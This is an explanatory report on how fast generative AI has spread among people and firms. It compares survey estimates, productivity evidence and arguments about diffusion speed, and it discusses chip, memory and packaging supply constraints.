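The surveys behind these figures differ. The early internet figures come from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and cover people of all ages. Children and the elderly probably used the internet less than working-age adults did, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates AI's lead. The government's computer surveys also used random samples, unlike the AI survey, which used an online panel. But these differences would have to be very large to reverse the result. Even if a third of the people counted as AI users in August 2024 were not really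 users, about 30 percent of adults would have been using AI, still well above the figures for computers and the internet. The choice of start dates matters more, and earlier dates for AI would make its rise look slower.

AI's lead over the personal computer was at first less clear at work. The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concluded that AI had spread there "as fast as" the personal computer. An October 2025 revision raised the estimate of overall use to 45 percent but kept that conclusion. The 2026 journal version changed "as fast as" to "faster than", although it and the revision both report that 27 percent of workers had used AI in the previous week.

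The later wording fits the corrected data better. About 33 percent of workers used AI for their jobs less than two years after ChatGPT's release, compared with 25 percent who used computers three years after the IBM PC. AI's lead has since become much clearer. By August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, about 44 percent of workers used AI, a level that personal computers took three times as long to reach.

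### Why surveys of AI use disagree

Other American surveys give anything from 16 to 75 percent, largely because they ask different questions.

| Survey | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA, 2026 | Adults | Ever | 75% |
| SSRS, May 2026 | Adults | In the past week | 65% |
| Bick and colleagues, second quarter of 2026 | Ages 18–64 | "Use", with no period given | 62% |
| Census Bureau, June 2025 | Adults | Anyone in the household, past two months | 57% |
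| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees | At work, at least a few times a year | 53% |
| CCIA, 2026 | Adults | Every day | 30% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees | At work, every day | 16% |

CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, reports the highest figure because it counts everyone who has ever used generative AI. People who tried a chatbot once and gave up still count, so this kind of total rarely falls. Bick and colleagues ask whether people "use" AI and let them decide how recent or frequent that use must be.

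*How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab monitor that brings together several surveys, reports that nearly 90 percent of AI users use it every week but only a quarter use it every day. Since 62 percent of working-age adults used AI in May 2026, this means about 55 percent were weekly users and about 15 percent were daily users.

SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found higher weekly use in the same month, even though its sample included people over 64. Its questions name ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and other products. This may remind people of uses they had forgotten or would not have thought of as generative AI.

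The Census Bureau's 57 percent includes respondents who hadn't used AI tools themselves but lived with someone who had. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) nevertheless introduces it as the share of Americans who have used them. If every household had two adults who took up AI independently of each other, 57 percent of households would include a user when only 34 percent of adults used AI. The true share of adults was probably higher than 34 percent, because many adults live alone and couples tend to have similar habits. It was probably still below the 54.5 percent that Bick and colleagues found in the third quarter of 2025. Some of that gap exists because the Census question covered only two months, but online panels may also overstate use.

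Gallup polls employees on how often they use AI at work. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup reported that 53 percent used it at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily. Gallup's wider definition of a user is one reason its 53 percent is higher than the 44 percent in the Bick survey.

For frequent use, the order is reversed. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that 28 percent of the employees Gallup polled in February 2026 used AI daily or weekly, while in the Bick survey nearly 40 percent had used it in the past week. Part of this difference comes from what each survey counts. Someone who uses AI twice a month, on varying dates, has an almost even chance of having used it in the past week, so that person may count as a user in the Bick survey but not as a weekly user in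 Gallup's.

Surveys disagree on whether use at work is rising. The Stanford monitor notes that Hartley and colleagues found a decrease, while Gallup and the Bick survey both found increases towards 50 percent. It also warns that people may overlook AI built into other software, such as autocomplete. People may also exaggerate their use. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve compared three surveys of AI adoption and listed respondents' wish to give a socially approved answer as one possible reason the surveys' results differed.

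### Company counts

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), equal to about 15 percent of the world's population. The number of people may be smaller, because the company cannot always tell which accounts belong to the same person. Someone with separate accounts for home and work can count twice, although a family that shares an account counts only once.

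Adding up different companies' figures would be a bigger mistake. Alphabet said in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion users a month. Many of those people also use ChatGPT, and a monthly count includes people who did not use the app in a given week. Even if nobody has more than one account with the same company, the two companies' combined weekly users could number anywhere from 1.2 billion to about 2.2 billion.

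A single company's counts are better for tracking how its growth has changed. ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, doubling about every eight months. Over the following year the count rose to 1.2 billion, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. The 1.2 billion figure covers all of OpenAI's products and the earlier ones only ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's own growth may have slowed even more.

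### The claim about 100 million users in two months

Probably the best-known statistic about how fast AI spread is that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. The figure comes from analysts at the bank UBS, not from OpenAI. They used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates how many people visit websites, to estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023. Reuters reported on their note that February.

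The estimate measured visitors to a website over one month. Someone who used both a phone and a laptop could have been counted twice, and someone who visited once counted as much as a daily user. Similarweb also estimated an average of about 13 million visitors a day, or roughly 400 million daily visits over 31 days, so the average visitor came on about four days that month.

ChatGPT attracted an enormous audience very quickly, but OpenAI did not announce 100 million weekly users until November 2023, about a year after release. That was still only just over 1 percent of the world's population, and ChatGPT could reach that many people so soon partly because billions were already online.

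### Large differences between countries

AI use is much less common in most poor countries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but adoption probably remains below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A free chatbot is of little use to someone without a suitable device, an affordable connection or reliable electricity.

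Microsoft publishes the best-known estimates for individual countries. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (January 2026) put the share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025 at 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates, 61 percent in Singapore and 28 percent in the United States, with a world average of about 16 percent. Microsoft takes anonymised records of activity on its own products and adjusts them for its share of each country's devices, for internet access and for population.

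These adjustments matter a great deal because Microsoft has far better data on Windows computers than on phones. Its estimate for the United States is half the 56 percent that Bick and colleagues found in the fourth quarter of 2025, but its estimate for Spain, 42 percent, is slightly higher than the 38 percent in the European Union's official survey. Microsoft therefore ranks Spain well above the United States, although the surveys show much lower use in Spain. Its figures are probably adequate for separating countries with very high use from those with very low use, but they are weak evidence for ranking the countries in between. They may be least reliable in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone.

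Nearly everyone in rich countries has internet access, so it cannot explain why AI use differs among them. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find large gaps in AI use at work between the United States and Europe, and within Europe. Differences in the kinds of workers and firms explain an important part of these gaps. AI use is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use it.

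### Education gaps in Europe

Free access has not made AI use equal within countries either. In the European Union, 49 percent of people with higher education used generative AI in 2025, compared with 22 percent of those with little formal education. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, asks whether internet use was more unequal when about as many people were online.

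Watanabe compares each country's generative AI use in 2025 with the year when its internet use was closest to that level. In Spain, 37.9 percent of people used generative AI in 2025, and 36.6 percent used the internet in 2003. The gap in use between people with high and low education was about 30 percentage points for AI and 56 points for the internet.

Sixteen countries had a year that matched to within five points. The median gap was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 points for the internet, and the AI gap was smaller in 15 of the 16. One possible explanation is that the cost of a computer and a connection kept many less educated people offline in the early 2000s, but the study does not test this.

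The size of the difference is uncertain. Germany, France, Sweden and other countries where the internet spread early are missing, because more people already used the internet in their first available survey than used AI in 2025. Populations have also become more educated since the early 2000s. When Watanabe accounts for this in choosing the matching year, the AI gap is only 10 or 11 points smaller, and only seven or eight countries can be matched.

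Students also affect the comparison. In Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, people with low education were more likely to use AI than the population as a whole. That group includes teenagers who have not finished school, and young people are especially likely to use AI. Across the European Union, 64 percent of people aged 16 to 24 used it in 2025, compared with 33 percent of everyone aged 16 to 74.

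## How far firms have put AI to work

About 44 percent of American workers use generative AI for their jobs, but only about a quarter of American businesses tell the Census Bureau they use AI. Both figures can be true because most businesses are tiny, while most people work for large ones. The figures also measure different things, since a company can have many employees who use chatbots and still operate much as it did before.

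### The Census Bureau's business survey

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups of 200,000. A different group receives the questions every two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the average number of replies in late 2025 at about 20,000.

In September 2023 the bureau began asking whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent to about 10 percent by late 2025, as Tabarrok reports in *AI and Employment* (2026). That wording left out a lot of use. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no.

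In November 2025 the bureau changed the question to cover AI "in any of its business functions", and the share rose to about 17 percent. It more than doubled in manufacturing but rose by only about half in professional services, where writing and analysis are often the product.

Figures from before and after the question changed are not directly comparable. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the bureau's results, shows a rise under the new question from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. If the old question would still have drawn a little under three fifths as many yes answers as the new one, about 14 percent of businesses would have said yes to it in October.

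The share of firms using AI grew faster during 2026, rising by 2.2 percentage points between mid-November and early May and by 5.1 points in the next five months. Firms have also become better at predicting their own use. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis study, described by TechInformed, found that firms in 2023 expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were.

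An apparent slowdown in AI use among large companies does not seem to have lasted. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data showing that AI use at companies with 250 or more employees had started to fall. Willison (2026) updated the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found that use at these companies rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

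The bureau changed its wording again in October 2026, this time because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. The first two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name has had no obvious effect on the answers.

### Why other surveys of firms give higher figures

The Census Bureau's main figure gives a two-person shop the same weight as a company with 50,000 employees. Surveys that give more weight to large employers produce higher figures because large companies are more likely to use AI. The table combines Allen's distribution of American firms with Willison's adoption rates, which average the six surveys up to early October 2026.

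| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | About 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

These rates average about 23 percent when every firm counts equally and about 34 percent when firms are weighted by their number of employees. The higher figure is the share of employees whose company uses AI somewhere, whether or not they use it themselves.

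Weighting explains only part of the disagreement. Senior managers' answers to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty in November 2025 implied that 78 percent of employees worked at firms that used AI, far above the Census Bureau's 18 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's answers by employment and gets 32 percent. On those numbers, weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys. Allen thinks the gap comes mainly from differences in sampling and in what each survey counts.

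The rest must come mainly from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen notes that firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use, since it was designed to measure that. Some respondents do not know what their colleagues do, and about a tenth answered "do not know". Senior managers know more about the whole company, but they may feel pressure to report that it is using AI.

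Payment records avoid these problems but have others. Ramp, a corporate card provider, found that 55.9 percent of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data cover only Ramp's customers, though FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the figure as more than half of all businesses. The data also omit free tools, and a company may pay for subscriptions that its staff rarely use.

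The highest figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey, whose 2026 survey found that nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one function. Benaich notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36 percent of the respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Very few businesses are that large, so the Census figure is the better guide to American firms in general.

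### Depth of use at work

Most firms that have adopted AI use it for only a few purposes. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of adopters used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the bureau asked about. Sales and marketing was the most common. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that most American firms use AI either not very intensively or not at all.

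Surveys of workers support the same conclusion. According to Allen, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, and 12 percent used it daily. Gallup found that daily use at work doubled from 8 percent in mid-2025 to 16 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

People also spend little of their working time using AI. They used generative AI in 5.3 percent of working hours in August 2026, which works out to about five hours in a 40-hour week for each weekly user. Average hours per user at work stayed flat between November 2024 and May 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed study by Bick and colleagues. Total use at work has so far grown mostly because more people use AI.

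To find out what people use AI for, the researchers showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government database. Workers picked the tasks they did, then the ones they regularly used AI for. The table gives some of the results, which combine four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026.

| Occupation or task | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% |
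| Software developers | 78.8% |
| Stockers and order fillers | 14.8% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% |
| Task: reading documents to gather technical information | 61.3% |
| Task: designing websites or web applications | 54.6% |
| Task: driving trucks or other vehicles | 0% |

Nearly four in five software developers use AI for something, but no single task has a usage rate above 70 percent.

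People doing the same task also differ a great deal in whether they use AI for it. The task explains only about 11 percent of the variation in use. The task and the individual worker together explain 44 percent, because some people use AI for many things and others for almost nothing. Age, sex, race and education account for little of the differences between workers.

Experience may be one reason. Among people who used AI for at least one task, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than recent starters in the same occupation. That could just be because enthusiasts start early. To address this, the researchers looked at workers whose other tasks were ones that people in general often use AI for. These workers were also more likely to use AI for a given task. The researchers estimate that a 10-point increase in use on a worker's other tasks raised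 use on that task by 5 to 7 points. If people do carry what they learn from one task to the next, they will use AI for more tasks over time even if the technology stops improving.

### Productivity, profits and jobs

The St. Louis Fed study gives a simple formula for how much AI adds to a country's productivity:

gain = sum over all tasks of (ω × a × g)

Here ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and g is how much more productive AI makes them. As a rough illustration, suppose AI makes people 20 percent more productive in the 5.3 percent of hours in which they use it. The total gain is 0.053 × 0.20, or about 1.1 percent. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, that is less than 0.3 percent a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the national figures. Computers had a similarly small effect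 in the 1970s and 1980s, when they were a small part of the economy.

As this would suggest, Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on national productivity. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but most of the pickup came before generative AI was widely used.

Controlled experiments are a better way to estimate g, though the best-known ones used older models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by staff, describes how management consultants at Boston Consulting Group performed with GPT-4 in 2023. They completed more tasks and did them better than consultants without it when the tasks were within its abilities, but did worse when they were not.

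In the other experiment, the research group METR randomly decided for each task whether experienced programmers could use early-2025 AI tools. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is poor evidence about programming in late 2026. The programmers' misjudgment of AI's effect matters more here, because most evidence on what AI does for firms consists of people's own estimates.

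*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

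There are more signs that AI has affected profits, but the evidence is weaker. In McKinsey's survey, 37 percent of respondents credited AI with some improvement in their organisation's operating profit, though nobody can check what profits would have been without it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms that use AI in more functions also tend to perform better commercially, but well-run firms may be more profitable and quicker to adopt AI.

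The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their number of employees over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent reported an increase and 2.6 percent a decrease. Two years later the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 percent, and 95.7 percent reported no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar for firms of different sizes, so the overall figures probably don't obscure large job cuts at a few big employers just because most firms are small.

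The few firms that have cut jobs may be an early sign of how deeper use of AI affects employment. In the same Census data, firms that used AI in more functions and spent more on adapting their operations to it were more likely to report a decrease in staff. The number of tasks for which workers used AI made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for those two factors. This suggests that reorganising around AI sometimes led to job cuts, and that giving employees a chatbot had little effect on staffing.

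Job records provide an independent check on what firms report. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026), economists at the AI company micro1, compared industries by how much of their work language models could do. Up to early 2026, they found no link between that share and job creation or job losses, at existing or new businesses. They point out that they would expect this result if AI had no effect on employment, or if it had a real effect that arrived gradually. In their model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once. The same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by only about a quarter of a percent, because new products and businesses have time to create work.

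### The productivity J-curve

Firms may be getting more out of AI than the figures show. A company that buys a machine records an investment, but one that pays staff to learn a new system or redesign a process normally records only a cost. National statistics also miss most of this spending. Measured productivity can therefore dip while firms prepare to use a new technology and climb steeply once they have finished. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper.

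Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for two years to redesign the work around AI. When they return, every worker produces 15 percent more.

| Year | Workers in production | Recorded output | Recorded output per worker | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $10.0 million |
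| 1 | 90 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $10.0 million |
| 2 | 90 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $10.0 million |
| 3 | 100 | $11.5 million | $115,000 | $11.5 million |

Recorded productivity falls by 10 percent for two years, then rises by 28 percent. The last column adds the value of the redesign, measured by what the ten workers would otherwise have produced. On that measure, productivity never falls, and it rises by 15 percent in the third year. The firm gives up $2 million of output and then gains $1.5 million a year, so it recovers the lost output within 16 months of the gains starting.

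Across a whole economy, the dip would be much shallower. If a quarter of all workers spent 2 percent of their time learning to use AI and rearranging their work, recorded productivity would be about 0.5 percent lower. That would still hide nearly half of the 1.1 percent gain in the earlier illustration.

Some direct evidence for a J-curve comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) uses Census data for 2017 and 2021, before chatbots spread, when factories mostly used other kinds of AI software. Manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, but those that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster.

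Two details complicate the comparison with the example. The faster growth was among early adopters that survived, so it leaves out those for which AI may have gone badly. The losses were also concentrated in older businesses, and about a third of those businesses' losses came from abandoning systematic ways of managing production. Abandoning those practices doesn't build a hidden asset, so some of the dip was probably real damage.

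People can also use the J-curve to excuse poor results, since low productivity today fits a technology that does not help much as well as it fits one that will bring large gains later. The explanation is persuasive only if firms are spending heavily on training and redesign, and if the earliest adopters pull ahead within a few years.

### The case that AI will spread like earlier technologies

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities improve quickly. They think the limits lie mainly in the organisations that would use it, and that higher test scores do little to remove them. Companies have to change how they work, regulators have to approve new uses, and people will not hand over important decisions to a system that sometimes fails unpredictably.

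This resembles what happened with electricity and computers, when the new machine was only a small part of what a firm had to change. Sarma and colleagues add that extending AI from software to the physical world requires robots and factories, which have to be built, and that workers or voters may resist.

The model of Esposito and Zhang is useful for seeing why reliability matters so much. A firm can have a person do a task, or have AI do it and a person check and correct the result. AI is the cheaper choice when:

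c + w × v < w

Here w is the cost of the person's time to do the task by hand, c is the cost of running the AI, including repeated attempts, and v is the time spent checking and correcting its output, as a fraction of the time the task would have taken by hand.

When checking the AI's work is slow, further falls in the price of AI save little. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, the person costs $50 an hour and the AI costs $2. If checking takes 36 minutes, v is 0.6 and the total is $32. Making the AI free would reduce the total only to $30, but making it reliable enough to check in six minutes would reduce it to $7.

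More capable AI can reduce v, so reliability may not remain a problem. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest where v depends on more than the AI's quality. If the law or a company's lawyers require a doctor to review each prescription, the review takes time even when the AI is right.

### The case that AI will speed its own adoption

Unlike earlier technologies, AI can do part of the work needed to adopt it. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, and computers did not write their own software. A capable agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, could connect a company's old databases, write the programs it needs, teach its staff and suggest a better way to organise the work. Adoption would then become cheaper as AI improved, and past technologies would be a poor guide to how fast AI spreads.

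Sarma and colleagues trace this view to writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects future AI systems to learn on the job much as a new employee does. A company can hire a good accountant without first rebuilding its office. When chips spread, co-invention was slow partly because people had to do all of it, whereas future AI could do some of it. Competition would also push firms to adopt AI, since those that waited could lose customers to rivals.

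New firms can avoid some of the obstacles to adopting AI because they have no old systems to replace. Manufacturers who electrified when they put up a new building had the same advantage. Esposito and Zhang cite studies that find 10 to 20 percent more new businesses in industries where AI can help people found one. However, these studies count applications and registrations, and many registered businesses never hire anyone. Even if AI helps founders write software quickly, they still have to find customers and obtain approvals.

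The main weakness of the argument is that some delays have causes other than a shortage of skilled work. An agent can draft an application to a regulator in minutes, but it cannot make the regulator decide faster. Managers who would lose their positions may block its plan to merge two departments. The argument works best for delays caused by missing software or expertise, which were important in the history of computers but were not the only ones.

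### What the 2026 evidence favours

Supporters of fast diffusion can point to software, where about 80 percent of programmers and developers use generative AI at work after less than four years. The rate is higher among computer and information research scientists, an occupation that includes many of the people who build AI. AI laboratories have strong reasons to use their own products, and Carollo and colleagues cite the use of AI coding tools to accelerate AI research. Sarma and colleagues caution that much of the evidence from laboratories comes from researchers who have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution, and that the most informative records, such as logs of who or what wrote the code, are mostly private.

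Both sides of the dispute should expect fast uptake in software, so it does not settle the matter. Programmers can test code with little effort, so v is low. They seldom need a regulator's permission to try a new tool, and they already know how to connect one piece of software to another. Adoption is more informative in jobs that AI could do well but where rules, liability or old systems hinder its use.

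In the St. Louis Fed study, Bick and colleagues predicted how many workers would use AI. They based their predictions on other researchers' scores of how much language models could speed up work in different occupations and tasks.

| Occupation or task | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 61% | 34% |
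| Task: prescribing medical treatments or devices | 26% | 5% |
| Task: researching laws and precedents | 28% | 50% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |

The pattern mostly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. AI use is far below the prediction in clerical and medical work, where employers standardise procedures and restrict what staff may do with confidential data, and above it among people who can decide how they work. Bick and colleagues consider these differences in working conditions a plausible explanation but did not test it. Clerical workers may also have less training or less to gain from AI. Some estimates rest on few people because the study includes any occupation with at least 20 respondents.

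Regulation does not keep whole industries from adopting AI, however. Finance is heavily regulated, yet 63 percent of its workers used generative AI by November 2025, about the same as in professional services. In health care and social assistance, 27.6 percent of businesses used AI in early October 2026, slightly more than the national average. The low rates for medical tasks suggest that much of this use is outside direct patient care. Rules seem to have more effect on which jobs within an industry use AI than on whether the industry uses it.

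The flat hours per user are harder to reconcile with the fast view. Models improved greatly between late 2024 and May 2026, and agents became able to do much longer tasks. If better AI were already removing the obstacles to deep use, the average user should have been spending more time with it. But new users probably start with an hour or two a week and pull down the average. Better AI may also finish the same work in less time, and an agent can run for hours while its user does something else. Surveys of human hours could therefore miss the kind of use that the fast view predicts.

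Evidence from the next few years could count heavily against either side. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be much weaker if AI use in prescribing, claims handling and similar work rose as quickly as it did in programming, before anyone changed the rules or rebuilt the systems. It would also be weaker if long-established companies began to go from first using AI to using it in most of their functions within a year or two, since the argument depends on organisations changing slowly.

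The opposing view would be hard to defend if capable agents had been cheap and widely available for several years and firms still used AI in only three or four functions. Another good test is whether firms spend less on training and integration for each dollar of AI they buy, as they should if agents do that work. The Census Bureau has begun asking businesses about such spending.

Some supporters of fast diffusion would not accept these tests, because their claim is about systems much more capable than today's. Sarma and colleagues concede that evidence from current AI may never settle that claim. But firms can already buy agents that write software and explain it to staff. A weaker version of the claim is that adoption gets steadily cheaper as these agents improve, and evidence of that should start to appear in firms' records well before the much more capable systems arrive.

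## How fast chip production and electricity supply can grow for AI

If companies start handing long tasks to AI agents, the agents will need chips and electricity to run. Chatbots and agents both run in data centres, the largest of which hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

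A short exchange with a chatbot uses little chip capacity and electricity, but an agent that works for hours uses much more. The supply of chips and electricity therefore matters more for how heavily people use AI than for how many people use it.

### Building a chip factory

A fab for the most advanced chips costs around $20 billion. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one company, TSMC, whose fabs are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC announced its first fab in Arizona in May 2020, started building in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Its first fab in Japan, which makes older types of chip, took two years and eight months from the start of construction to volume production.

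Most of the cost of a chip factory is machinery. The hardest machine to get is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and each costs roughly $200 million. ASML sold 44 in 2024, so when chip makers all expand in the same year, some have to wait.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Designing a new AI chip | A year or longer |
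| Building and equipping a fab | Two to four years |
| Raising yields on a new process | Months to more than a year |
| Making, packaging and shipping a batch of chips | About four months |

The design time comes from IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. For the last row, Epoch AI assumes a fab makes the logic die, the part that does the calculations, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Designers can work on a new chip while the fab is being built, so the times can overlap.

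Chip makers also have a financial reason to expand cautiously, since they may lose money on every wafer if they build too much, as opposed to losing some sales if they build too little. Suppose a $20 billion fab can process 50,000 wafers a month, and its owner spreads the cost over five years. The fab costs $4 billion a year whether or not anyone buys its chips. That adds about $6,700 to the cost of each wafer if the fab runs full, and about $11,100 if it runs at 60 percent of capacity.

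### Packaging and memory

A leading AI chip combines logic dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds data and feeds it to the logic at high speed. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins the memory and logic using a method called CoWoS, which places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. A shortage of logic dies, HBM or CoWoS capacity limits how many chips can be made, even if the other two are plentiful.

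The main bottleneck in AI chip production has changed over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Packaging lines are evidently much quicker to add than whole fabs.

Memory became the next bottleneck. The four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025. Their share rose partly because US export controls had stopped sales to China, but they were also putting more memory in each chip. Nvidia's B300 carries more than twice as much as its H200. The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about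 $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

AI used only 11 or 12 percent of advanced logic, which made it easier to obtain than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Phones, personal computers and networking equipment used most of the rest, so an AI company that wanted more advanced logic could outbid the makers of those products. It could hardly do the same for HBM, which had few buyers outside AI.

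### Shortages and gluts

Fabs take years to build, so the industry tends to swing between too few chips and too many. In a shortage, prices rise and several companies decide to build fabs. The new fabs open at about the same time, sometimes after demand has weakened, and prices fall. Companies then cut investment, which leaves them short of capacity when demand recovers.

The swings are visible in world chip sales reported by the industry body World Semiconductor Trade Statistics. The figures are in dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

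| Year | World chip sales | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $51 billion | |
| 1995 | $144 billion | Boom in personal computers |
| 1998 | $126 billion | Memory glut and Asian financial crisis |
| 2000 | $204 billion | Internet boom |
| 2001 | $139 billion | Internet bust |
| 2018 | $469 billion | High memory prices |
| 2019 | $412 billion | Memory glut |
| 2022 | $574 billion | End of the pandemic shortage |
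| 2023 | $527 billion | Memory glut |
| 2025 | $792 billion | AI boom |

Semiconductor sales grew by an average of 8 percent a year between 1990 and 2025, despite falling by almost a third in 2001. They were highest in 2025, so they show no sign of levelling off. The research firm IC Insights counted 33 billion semiconductor devices shipped in 1978 and just over a trillion in 2018, an increase of about 9 percent a year. However, the count was only slightly higher in 2021, at about 1.15 trillion. Recent growth in sales has therefore come more from expensive chips than from larger numbers of them.

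The chip shortage of 2020–23 began when car makers, expecting a long slump, cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020. When car sales recovered, fabs had already promised the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. A car can contain more than a thousand chips, and a manufacturer cannot finish it if one is missing. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage reduced car production by 7.7 million vehicles in 2021. Many of the missing chips were cheap, older types that few companies wanted to build new fabs for.

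Buyers responded by ordering more than they needed and building up stocks. When demand for phones and computers weakened in 2022, these buyers stopped ordering, and memory sales fell by more than a quarter in 2023. Memory makers cut production and investment just as AI companies were starting to need far more HBM.

The result was a new memory shortage. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so manufacturers that switch to it have much less capacity left for phone and computer memory. Carollo and colleagues report that memory prices had climbed by mid-2026 because data-centre demand outstripped production. Together, the increases in memory and software prices were large enough to raise American inflation. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, which would shift some of the risk of the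 next glut to them.

### How AI has grown faster than the chip industry

Total capacity to make chips grows slowly. In 2024 the trade association SEMI expected it to grow by 6 percent that year and 7 percent in 2025, and capacity for the most advanced chips to grow by 13 and 17 percent. But Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

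Part of the gap comes from better chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives 1.68, so spending on the chips must have grown about 68 percent a year. That spending has bought a growing share of the world's chip output at higher prices.

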